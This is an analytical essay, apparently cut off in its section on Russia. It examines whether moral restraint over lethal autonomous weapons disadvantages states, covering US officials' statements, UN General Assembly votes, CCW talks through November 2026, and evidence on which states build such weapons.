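# Moral disagreement among states over lethal autonomous weapons, and its effect on military AI development

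## What is the claim that moral restraint puts some states at a disadvantage?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The United States Department of Defense adopted nearly the same definition in November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. States disagree about whether such a weapon may kill a person. Some governments want a ban, and others reject any new treaty. This disagreement worries a number of officials, officers and scholars, most of them American. Their worry is roughly that countries with moral objections will hold back, countries without them won't, and the countries that held back will then either lose on the battlefield or drop their objections.

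The worry that moral restraint puts some states at a disadvantage combines a claim about ethics, a claim about what armies buy, a claim about tactics and a forecast. Evidence for one of these can easily be mistaken for evidence for all of them, partly because the worry sounds like common sense.

### Degrees of human control

Specialists sort weapons by the part a human plays in each attack. With a human in the loop, a person approves every attack. For example, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that American pilots fly from the ground, decides when to fire. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The land-based Patriot air defence system and the Aegis system on warships both have a mode like this for incoming threats. Scharre (2017) wrote in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons* that more than thirty nations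 had defensive weapons of this kind. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or stands by to stop it. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and attacks them without further permission.

So weapons of this kind already existed when most of the statements below were made public. They mostly shoot at other machines, though. The moral argument is about a weapon that picks out human beings, and neither Patriot nor Harpy does that, even if people may well die when they fire. (Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft in 2003, a case Scharre lists in slides that the research company NSI (2018) put online.)

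Decision-support systems propose or rank targets, or other courses of action, for a human to approve. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes an example from Iraq, where some American units used a program to find the safest convoy routes from records of past attacks. One road was so dangerous that convoys stopped using it. Attacks there then stopped too, so the road gradually came to look safe in the data. The program recommended it, a convoy took it, and soldiers died. The software could only recommend routes, but a person who follows every recommendation exercises no real control. A state can therefore keep a rule requiring human approval while machines make more and more of the choices.

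### What the moral disagreement is about

One objection to letting machines kill is based on human dignity. A soldier who kills can understand what he is doing, and he can hesitate. A machine has no understanding of what a life is, so on this view, letting it choose who dies treats the victim as an item to process, which is wrong even when the target is lawful and the aim is perfect. Pfaff, a professor at the US Army War College, groups such worries under the dehumanisation of warfare. He says the underlying difference between people and machines is that humans "give a damn", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland.

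Another objection is that nobody is responsible for what the machine does. When an ordinary weapon kills the wrong people, someone is responsible at least in principle, whether the operator who misused it or the developer or manufacturer who designed or built it badly. With a complex learning system, they can all do their jobs properly and the machine can still kill someone it shouldn't have, for reasons nobody can fully reconstruct. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. Pfaff reports a related argument by Hin-Yan Liu. International law makes it a crime to bring child soldiers onto the battlefield regardless of how the children behave, and Liu holds that part of the crime lies in introducing fighters who cannot bear responsibility. Autonomous weapons cannot bear it either, so he would ban them too. Pfaff himself is more concerned about habit, and argues that if nobody is held responsible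 for repeated violations, people stop applying the rules, eventually even to each other.

One reply to both arguments is that machines might kill fewer innocent people. Its best-known advocate is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He argues that a robot doesn't fear for its life, get angry or want revenge, so it should be less prone to the crimes that soldiers commit out of fear and anger. His argument is about what machines could do, and gives little evidence about any particular weapon. Pfaff's position is still fairly close to Arkin's. He denies that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, and he points out that soldiers rarely have the full awareness of a target area that some campaigners demand of anyone supervising a machine. Where no operator can step in, he would allow such weapons only if commanders can trust them to do at least as well as human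 soldiers.

These arguments partly address different questions. The objection from dignity applies however well the weapons perform, while Arkin's reply is only about performance. This makes it hard to infer a government's moral views from its weapons. A government may build autonomous weapons because it thought hard about the ethics and sided with Arkin, or forbid them simply because it distrusts the software. A difference in arsenals is therefore not enough to show moral asymmetry in the strict sense, which means that states differ in how wrong they think machine killing is and accept different limits as a result.

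### Where the claim comes from

Robert Work was the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian from 2014 to 2017 and a leading advocate of the "third offset", a plan to preserve American military superiority over Russia and China, largely through artificial intelligence and autonomy. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015), he told a think-tank audience that only humans should decide when to use lethal force. He quoted Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, on a future "fully roboticized unit" that could operate independently. He then offered the hypothesis that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link, do not trust them, and "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As evidence, he said the Soviet Union had conceived its system for finding and striking distant targets as completely automated.

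The regimes in Work's hypothesis automate because they distrust their own soldiers, and the passage doesn't mention moral scruples. Nor did he expect automation to give them an advantage. He immediately went on to name America's people as its advantage at the start of the competition, and predicted, in cruder language, that they would thrash their counterparts from authoritarian countries. If he was right, the state that keeps its humans in charge wins. Something like moral discomfort appears only once in the speech, on the separate subject of enhancing soldiers, which he said adversaries were pursuing and the United States might not be comfortable with.

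He came closer to the claim at a Washington Post event in March 2016. "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision," he said, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. But he said the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and the Pentagon had not fully worked out how it would then compete. He added that some adversaries "might not be too deterred" from giving a machine lethal authority. That could reflect a moral difference, but the motive he spelled out was again political. In the Post's report, which the Daily Herald ran as *The killer robot threat*, he suggested that autonomous weapons might attract authoritarian regimes because they concentrate the power to act in the hands of a few leaders.

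Work's refusal also had exceptions from the beginning. In March he exempted tasks that are too fast for human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. His earlier December speech had also included air defence, using Israel's Iron Dome as the model. Iron Dome's software works out which incoming rockets will land on empty ground and does not fire at them. So the American limit, as he described it, already let machines act on their own where speed matters most.

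In August 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned that the United States might "hobble itself" by insisting on human control if its adversaries let their robots fire without it. He also thought Work was too optimistic in believing that humans and machines together would beat machines alone, according to an article reposted in *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (Hurst, 2016). Army leaders responded the same day that they feared robots without a human in the loop would shoot civilians.

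The fullest version of the claim also appeared that month, in *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*, by two US Army colonels, one of them retired, and a War College professor (Brecher, Niemi and Hill, 2016). The article describes a game in which two combatants each choose between full autonomy and human control. Neither wants full autonomy, since humans might lose control of the weapons. But a fully autonomous force makes decisions faster, and it keeps fighting when the enemy jams its radio links, which a force under human control can't count on doing. Each side therefore fears being the only one to hold back, and both may end up with weapons that neither wanted. The article adds that America's adversaries are "bound by a different code of ethics or morality" and that American forces could run into "a less scrupulous enemy". Brecher, Niemi and Hill recommend rewriting Directive 3000.09, the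 Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and building the weapons.

The first half of this argument doesn't depend on the second. Two equally scrupulous states would face the same temptation as long as each feared that the other might give in. The evidence for the second half is also weak. Brecher and colleagues quote Work's hypothesis as proof that rivals have a different morality, but leave out his later statement that America's people are its edge. They interpret the quotation to mean that autocracies may want automation to extend state control, which is a motive of self-interest. In their historical example, the great powers tried to restrain submarine warfare by treaty in the 1930s, but once war came, the United States, a democracy, and Germany, a dictatorship, both abandoned the limits as soon as it suited them. The example therefore doesn't show scruples holding back only one side.

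Discussions of the subject often mention General Paul Selva alongside Work, but he is an odd person to cite in support of the claim. As vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he was the second-highest officer in the American armed forces. In August 2016, as Scharre's slides quote him, he called the speed and accuracy that artificial intelligence could bring to command "very compelling". But that year he also described weapons that relieve humans of the decision to inflict violence as "a fairly bright line that we're not willing to cross". In July 2017 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he didn't think it reasonable "to put robots in charge" of whether to take a human life, according to Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* (2017). The article also reports that he acknowledged a "raucous debate" on the question inside the military.

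Selva was answering Senator Gary Peters of Michigan at a hearing on his own reappointment, and he spoke in favour of keeping the ethical rules of war in place, according to a CNN report carried by WTVR (2017). The warning that America's enemies wouldn't hesitate to use such weapons seems to have come from Peters, though the source for this is a summary on an advocacy site, Causes' *U.S. Military vs. Out-of-Control Killer Robots*, and deserves some caution. Selva's statements quoted here support only the part of the claim that American officers feel a moral limit. They don't show whether rivals feel one, or whether the limit would make the United States lose a war.

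By 2020, a writer could assert this claim without arguing for it. Pfaff opens his article by saying that adversaries "who do not have these ethical concerns" are pressing on with development while Americans debate, and concludes that the Pentagon has "little choice but to proceed". His example is China's vow to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030. The vow shows ambition, which the United States shares, but Pfaff cites no Chinese statement about the ethics of machine killing.

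Work had become vice chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to his biography in NDIA's *Robert Work*. The Commission, an American advisory body, reported in 2021. Discussing its findings on a podcast from the software company DataRobot, he said the competition was "much more about values". He was explaining why ordinary citizens should care about technologies that would change life in general, and the remark doesn't bear on who would let a machine kill.

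Lieutenant General Richard Moore, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for plans and programs, gave the bluntest version of this claim on 20 July 2023 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The event was about cyber and electronic warfare, according to Hudson's announcement, *Sharpening the Air Force’s Cyber and Spectrum Edge* (2023). Someone asked when the United States would deploy lethal autonomous weapons, and whether it was ethical to keep humans involved once the technology was available. Crosswalk's *U.S. Approach to AI in Warfare Would Reflect "Judeo-Christian" Values* includes this question, which many retellings of the answer omit. Moore replied that what an adversary would do depended on "who plays by the rules of warfare and who doesn't". He described American society as "a Judeo-Christian society" with a moral compass, then said, "Not everybody does," and that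 some were willing to pursue their ends by any means. He added "and we'll have to be ready for that", according to the fuller quotation in Defense One's *Pentagon AI more ethical than adversaries’ because of ‘Judeo-Christian society’* (2023).

With those last words, Moore turned a boast into a planning assumption. He named no country and gave no evidence, and the religious part of his claim is weak because, as Defense One pointed out, Russia's leaders were then justifying their invasion of Ukraine as a defence of Christian society. He also did not commit the Air Force to a permanent limit. He said it was studying, among other questions, when to let an algorithm do things on its own "that maybe we are or aren't comfortable with". He later softened his position slightly. In an email to the Washington Post, whose report Stars and Stripes (2023) carried, he wrote that the Air Force would not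 let AI take actions unless it could ensure that the information behind them accorded with American values. He allowed that this might not be unique to the United States, but he did not expect it of any potential adversary.

The same report contains a stronger reply than the objections to Moore's theology. Mark Metcalf, a retired US naval officer at the University of Virginia, studied public statements on China's approach to military AI. He found its ethics "different in its roots", with the Communist Party deciding what counts as ethical, but he also found reluctance to hand over control. In his account, the Party wants the technology without weakening its own power, and the worst case of letting an algorithm run a weapon is that "the party loses control". Metcalf's reading points towards tighter human control, whereas Work predicted full automation from nearly the same trait, a regime's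 fear of losing power. They could both be right about different weapons or different parts of an army. But a regime's being authoritarian does not by itself imply that it will delegate killing, and neither man's explanation relies on a missing moral compass.

### The four premises

With the rhetoric removed, the claim needs four things to be true:

1. States differ in how wrong they hold machine killing to be.
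2. The difference changes which weapons they build and use.
3. Holding back costs military advantage.
4. The state that holds back therefore loses, or gives up its limits.

Speeches about values are weak evidence of a moral difference between states, because they are easy to make and every government makes them. The premise would be weaker if democracies and autocracies turned up on both sides of the argument over binding limits, or if governments' objections followed their interests, so that a state condemned weapons it could not build and stopped objecting once it could. It would also be weaker if the supposedly scrupulous states were holding back for other reasons, and some of the American caution seems to have other causes. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that in May 2017 Work attributed it to the Pentagon's slow testing procedures, in which officials convince themselves that machines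 "will do exactly what you expect them to". The Center for Public Integrity found that many officers were deeply sceptical of giving robots full control, because their careers had taught them the importance of controlling a battlefield. Some critics raised ethical objections, but others worried about hacked code and unpredictable behaviour, which could concern a commander under any government.

States that differ morally might still have similar arsenals. A democracy built Harpy, and by Scharre's account Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey bought it, with China reportedly copying it afterwards. But Harpy is only one weapon, and because it hunts radars, a state could buy it with few moral qualms. A better test would compare states with similar money, technology and enemies but different moral positions. If they build the same weapons, the moral difference isn't affecting what they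 build. Forecasts also help when they are specific enough to be proved wrong, as when Brecher and colleagues told readers to expect battalions of autonomous Russian robots in 2018.

Whether moral restraint puts a state at a military disadvantage is an empirical question, and the usual argument that it does rests on speed and jamming. The Center for Public Integrity notes that a human takes about a quarter of a second just to react to something he sees, and a weapon that needs approval by radio cannot get it when the link goes down. The disadvantage would seem less serious if trials or combat showed that human approval added little to the total time of an attack, or that humans caught mistakes that mattered more than the delay. Evidence that the machines are unreliable would also weaken the argument, because a weapon gives no advantage if its own side is afraid to switch it on. Pfaff mentions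 three armed ground robots that the United States sent to Iraq in 2007 and reportedly never used, because their guns moved when they should not have.

Work's evidence that people and machines do best together was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat both grandmasters and machines. One chess tournament is weak evidence about combat, and chess programs have become far stronger since, so Kendall may have had the stronger argument. Even so, the size of the disadvantage depends on what the restraint forbids. If a state already lets machines shoot down missiles and fight in cyberspace, any disadvantage from requiring human approval would be mainly in attacks on people and on the vehicles and buildings they occupy. Examples from missile defence therefore can't show how large it is.

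The last premise is the hardest to test because it allows two outcomes and sets no date. If a state keeps its limits and hasn't lost a war, a believer can say that the defeat is still to come. To be testable, the premise needs to specify a time period and a mechanism. It would then count as evidence against the premise if a state kept its limits for many years, facing an armed rival that had none, and stayed secure. So would a state making up for the loss some other way. Work has described American strategy this way, as a habit of offsetting an enemy's strengths where matching it tank for tank made no sense.

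It is easier to find evidence that a state gave up its restraint than that it lost because of it, since policies have dates and officials explain them. If a rival's conduct led the state to relax its limits, the rival should have moved first, and the officials who relaxed them should have had evidence of it. The claim would not explain limits that were loosened before the rival moved, because the technology got cheaper, or because officials came to share Arkin's view of the ethics. Brecher and colleagues, and Pfaff, warn about unscrupulous rivals and urge the United States to go ahead in the same article. A government could take that advice because it believed its rivals had no scruples, whether or not it was right. A looser US policy would then show what Americans thought of Russia and China, but very little about what those countries were prepared to do.

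## Which states want binding limits, and which refuse them?

Most governments say they want binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel refuse them, and several American allies with large arms industries seem to resist them more quietly. This division is not what General Moore's remark about who plays by the rules of warfare would lead one to expect.

Governments debate limits on autonomous weapons in two places. The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority, but its resolutions on the subject are not binding. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who meet in Geneva, can add binding protocols to their treaty, as they have done for blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. But they decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a new protocol.

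### The votes in New York

The General Assembly first voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in 2023 and has voted on one every year since. Each draft goes to the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament questions, and then to the full Assembly, usually in December. The totals below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
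|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – |

In the first committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the text, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023*. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia complained that the text would undermine what states had built in the CCW. In the full Assembly that December, the four votes against came from Belarus, India, Mali and Russia, while the United States and Ukraine voted in favour, according to *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* from the progressive news site Common Dreams.

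The opposition shrank to three states in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In 2025 it grew to five states in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and six in the full Assembly, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

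The most recent vote was in October 2026 and, judging by the date, was probably the committee's. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained.

The United States went from voting with Ukraine to voting with Russia and North Korea in under three years. One possible reason is that the resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly affirmed that autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war, in 2025 it asked the CCW to finish its preparatory text "with a view to future negotiation", and in 2026 it called for the negotiations themselves. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in December 2025 the United States also voted against a much milder resolution on military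 AI, which arranged little more than informal discussions in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A change of administration in Washington seems a better explanation than a change in what Americans think about machines killing people. India moved the other way. It voted against the weak text of 2023 but was not among the five states that opposed the stronger one of 2026.

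### The text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW parties told a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", but left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for thirty days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and worked from a draft that he kept revising. It held its last two sessions in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to the calendar in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

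On 4 September the group adopted its report by consensus. In den Bosch described the contents the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an automatic, unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system and states that international humanitarian law applies to such systems. It requires control and human judgment so that any use complies with the law, and it includes measures to reduce risk and keep humans accountable. The description alone was some progress, because states had failed for over a decade to agree on what they were discussing. The American delegate said agreement on a description had "long eluded us".

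But the final text left out much of what treaty supporters cared about. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it no longer covers the design and development of the weapons, and it refers only to international humanitarian law where the draft had referred to international law as a whole. It also drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for weakening the text. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations", which he or she did not name, had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

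Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had put the number of states that support a binding instrument at 130. About fifty governments apparently favoured a treaty in general but had not taken the harder step of agreeing to start negotiating one from a particular text in a particular year. Both counts come from organisations that campaign for a treaty, so they are unlikely to be too low.

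### The conference of November 2026

The next step was for the Review Conference to decide, which the CCW parties hold every five years. Before it met, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* that they wanted a protocol within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to AFP. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, thought fifteen months would be enough.

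The conference opened on 16 November and stalled before noon because Russia objected to letting observers take part, including the European Union and campaign groups. Without Russia's agreement, the conference had no agenda. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, moved the delegates into private informal talks. Russia kept formal sessions blocked for much of the week, according to the Italian news site Notizie.it (2026), and the delegates negotiated over single words until about 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

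States agreed to two more years of work towards "the elaboration of an international instrument", a wording chosen because some countries refused "negotiation". The expert group is to report to a meeting of the parties in 2028, and the final document does not mention a legally binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, according to an AP report published in the Los Angeles Times as *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The group must again work by consensus, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's account. Any state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can therefore do the same in 2028.

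Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which supported the treaty, also softened their positions in the last hours of the talks. A Brazilian diplomat explained that they were afraid of "leaving the conference empty-handed". About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' summary of Reuters reporting, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

### What each government wanted

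Because much of the bargaining was private, some governments' positions are known mainly from what other diplomats told reporters. Two European Union diplomats cited by Notizie.it said the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding regulation along with Russia. "You can blame Russia, but they are not the only ones," the Brazilian diplomat said. "Some people are hiding behind Russia."

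If he was right, public statements understate the resistance. Britain, Japan and South Korea did not speak against binding rules when they addressed the preparatory meeting in September. They praised the consensus and asked for a way forward that everyone could support. When Russia is certain to object, asking for consensus has nearly the same effect as objecting, and it does a government much less political damage at home.

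Turkey is a similar case. Its delegate welcomed the text as "a solid basis" for a future mandate, according to a separate United Nations transcript of the expert group's last session. The evidence that Turkey opposed binding rules comes from others. For Ukraine there is only second-hand evidence in the other direction, from the Guardian as relayed by Antena 3 and the Ukrainian site LB.ua.

| State | What it wanted | On whose account |
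|---|---|---|
| Russia | More talks, no new restrictions, and each state to decide how humans exercise control | Its own |
| United States | Several more years of expert work, leading to a non-binding instrument | Its own for the expert work; AFP for the rest |
| Israel | More talks that settle nothing in advance; no binding rules | Its own for the talks; Notizie.it and Kommersant for the refusal |
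| Britain | A new mandate with broad support; no binding treaty | Its own for the mandate; Common Dreams, relaying The National, for the refusal |
| France | Possibly a negotiating mandate in September; a document with binding and non-binding parts in November | Its own for September; Notizie.it for November |
| Germany | An "international instrument" in place of a binding protocol | Notizie.it |
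| Japan | Rules that can command consensus; no binding regulation | Its own for the consensus; Notizie.it for the refusal |
| South Korea | Talks that include all major states; no binding regulation | Its own for the talks; Notizie.it for the refusal |
| Turkey | More work on the September text; no binding regulation | Its own for the text; Notizie.it for the refusal |
| Ukraine | A protocol, or at least willingness to accept one | Antena 3 and LB.ua, relaying the Guardian |

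Reports conflict on where France and Germany stand. In early November, according to Common Dreams, the Guardian counted them in a coalition of fifty states calling for action. After the conference, according to Antena 3, the Guardian listed both among the countries that opposed a new binding law. Antena 3's account also describes European and NATO states as generally open to a protocol, which can't be right if Britain, France, Germany and Turkey all opposed one. The French proposal may explain part of the confusion, because a government that wants a document with some binding parts can appear on either list, depending on who compiles it.

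Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept, while the Russians obstructed on purpose. The two governments differed more in how they negotiated than in what they wanted, since neither was willing to commit to binding rules.

Most accounts of November left out India. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September the Geneva funding group Lex International had named India as one of the "key opponents of negotiations", along with the United States, Russia and Israel. This description fits India's own statement that month fairly well, in which India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

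### China's narrow ban

China is the only major military power that has said it would support a ban. In April 2018 its delegation told the expert group that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. The scope of such a ban would depend largely on how "fully autonomous" is defined.

China's working paper for the group that month defines lethal autonomous weapons by five features. The weapon is lethal, it is autonomous, meaning that no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It also kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings so that its abilities grow beyond what humans expected. In a second paper, in 2022, China called weapons with these five features "unacceptable" and proposed to prohibit them. It called autonomous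 weapons acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

Few real weapons would meet this definition. The Israeli Harpy is autonomous in the ordinary sense, but it attacks only radars, so it doesn't kill regardless of target, and it doesn't learn. A drone that hunted people by their appearance would also escape the ban if it had an off switch. The ban would cover only weapons that attack indiscriminately and can't be stopped. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and commanders are unlikely to want a weapon they can't stop.

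On a cynical reading, which may well be right, China gets credit for supporting a ban and gives up nothing. But the definition also fits Mark Metcalf's view that the Communist Party's worst fear is losing control, since a party with that fear would sincerely want to outlaw weapons that nobody can switch off. Either motive would lead to the same working paper, so we can't infer China's motive from it.

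China has since said little to clarify its position. It abstained in the committee votes of 2023 and 2026. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate spoke for under a minute and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In November, however, the Guardian reported that China had expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. The two reports are compatible, because a protocol built on China's own definition would restrict China very little.

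According to Human Rights Watch, the restrictions in the September text apply to systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Using such a system is already illegal, so the text, like China's proposal, would ban what the law already forbids, though it describes autonomous weapons more broadly than China does. Brazil complained that the final edit dropped even the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

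### Is the division a moral one?

Nearly every government says it supports human control over these weapons. This is the first difficulty for the claim about moral disadvantage, which implies that governments with scruples would be on one side of the dispute and governments without them on the other. Russia told the September meeting that human control was an important element in complying with the law. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment, and the text containing them passed by consensus. The two camps disagree about whether anyone else may hold a state to this principle, and about who decides what counts as control. Russia wants to leave the "specific forms and methods" to each state.

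Opponents of binding limits argue mainly from law. Russia holds that existing law applies fully to these weapons and sees no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. Supporters also make legal arguments. Austria's delegate said that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine existing law.

Some opponents of a treaty also argue that the weapons could do some good. *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (Al Arabiya English, 2021) cites sources close to the talks who named Russia, India and the United States as doubting the need for a treaty, and reports that the United States had already pointed to benefits such as precision. Russia made a similar case in September 2026, referring to "big advantages" for humanitarian law. This is roughly Ronald Arkin's moral argument that machines may kill fewer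 innocent people. It is very convenient for a government that makes weapons, and neither statement included any evidence for it, but giving a different ethical answer doesn't make the opponents indifferent to ethics.

Some supporters speak about ethics directly. According to a United Nations summary of the meeting, Egypt said when explaining its vote in 2023 that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people. Cuba argued in September 2026 that no algorithm could replace the legal and ethical obligations of states and individuals. Panama and Ireland regretted that ethical considerations had disappeared from the text.

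The type of regime is a poor guide to a state's position. Neither Egypt nor Cuba is a liberal democracy. The five states that voted against in October 2026 were two democracies and three dictatorships. The 31 governments that put forward the 2025 resolution included Austria, Ireland and New Zealand as well as Cuba and Venezuela. By the test in the previous section, this counts against the first premise, at least in the version that says a state's scruples depend on its political system.

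States' positions match their arms industries much more closely. The United States, Russia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey all make advanced weapons, and all reportedly resisted binding rules. France and Germany also make advanced weapons, and they wanted something weaker than a protocol. Most of the seven states that proposed negotiations have little military industry, and Panama has no army. The main exception is Brazil, which builds military aircraft.

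A vote on a related question in December 2025 shows the same thing more clearly. The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. Six of the nine states that voted against have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Since the opposition was so concentrated among nuclear-armed states, those states more likely objected to outsiders making demands about their arsenals than acted on a shared moral belief about machines.

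The threats a country faces only partly explain its position. Israel and South Korea live next to armed enemies and, as one would expect, resisted binding rules. But Ukraine, which is fighting an invasion in which drones are very important, voted for the 2023 resolution and was reportedly open to a protocol in 2026. Norway borders Russia, belongs to NATO and makes missiles, yet it helped Brazil and Ireland organise a statement by 47 states in favour of negotiations. Ukraine and Norway are the strongest evidence that states act on more than self-interest. Ukraine's case is weaker than it looks, because a country can safely accept a protocol that Russia is sure to veto, and if Russia did agree to one, Ukraine would gain more from it than almost any other state.

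A state's position on a treaty is also limited evidence of its moral views. A government may think it wrong for machines to kill people and still refuse a treaty because it expects its rivals to cheat. Singapore's delegate gave a version of this reason in September, saying that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The American refusal is therefore compatible with the scruples that Robert Work and General Selva expressed, but it can't be evidence for them. Similarly, a yes vote may show only that a government wants other states' weapons restricted.

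The contents of the proposed treaty are perhaps better evidence. Anyone who believes that letting a machine choose who dies violates human dignity should want to ban every autonomous weapon that targets people, however accurate it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want that ban, but the September text doesn't contain it. Stop Killer Robots complained in August that states at the expert group hadn't addressed the question at all. Most supporters asked for a "two-tier" treaty, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. This is closer to a worry about unreliable machines than to a belief that letting machines choose who dies is wrong in itself, although some governments may hold the stronger view and ask for the weaker treaty because they might get it.

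In the September transcript, twelve states asked for a mandate to negotiate: Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. On a rough and generous estimate, five of them (Austria, Brazil, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland) have arms industries that could produce a sophisticated autonomous weapon, which they might have to give up under a treaty. Many more countries could build simple armed drones, so the number of supporters that could build some kind of autonomous weapon is higher and probably rising. But a two-tier treaty would leave many autonomous weapons legal, so even these five might have to give up fairly little.

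None of the twelve promised in those statements to forgo autonomous weapons if there is no treaty. They offered restraint on the condition that the rules also bind their rivals. The claim that scruples put a state at a disadvantage concerns a more demanding kind of restraint, in which a state holds back while its rivals go ahead.

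## Do states build and use what their stated positions suggest?

Stated positions are a poor guide to what states build. Chile has called for a ban on autonomous weapons but has bought Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds and attacks radars without further human approval. Russia refuses binding rules and Ukraine was reportedly open to them, yet in 2026 both were apparently testing drones that choose their own targets. Comparing states' positions with their weapons needs some care, though, because people use "autonomous" to mean very different things.

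### Four kinds of evidence

Companies have commercial reasons to call a drone autonomous, so their claims are weak evidence that it is. A test shows what a weapon can do under conditions the tester chose. An army that has fielded a weapon may keep its autonomous mode switched off. Verifying that a weapon attacked without human approval is much harder, because it requires evidence that nobody was steering it and that software chose the target, rather than an operator choosing it before launch.

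Writers on the subject often blur the difference between using a weapon that has an autonomous mode and using it in that mode. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, states that forces have used weapons "with a fully autonomous mode" to attack in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and that both sides in Ukraine have used them too. This would be true even if a human had approved every one of those attacks. Heller concedes in a footnote that it is unclear whether his two examples from Ukraine, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher, ever flew fully autonomously, since a human normally supervises both.

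Campaigners can be just as vague. In November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots warned of growing reports that armies were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons, but they named no case in their joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

Terminal guidance causes further confusion. An operator picks out a tank on a screen, and software steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. This is not an autonomous weapon system by the definition used here, because a human selected the target. But the boundary depends on how precisely the human has to choose. If the operator picks a stretch of road and the software picks a truck on it, each has made part of the selection. Most of the important cases from 2026 are of this mixed kind.

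### Russia

The Lancet is a drone that circles an area and then dives on a target, which Heller describes as preselected. If a person selected the target, the Lancet is an example of terminal guidance and isn't good evidence that Russia lets machines choose targets.

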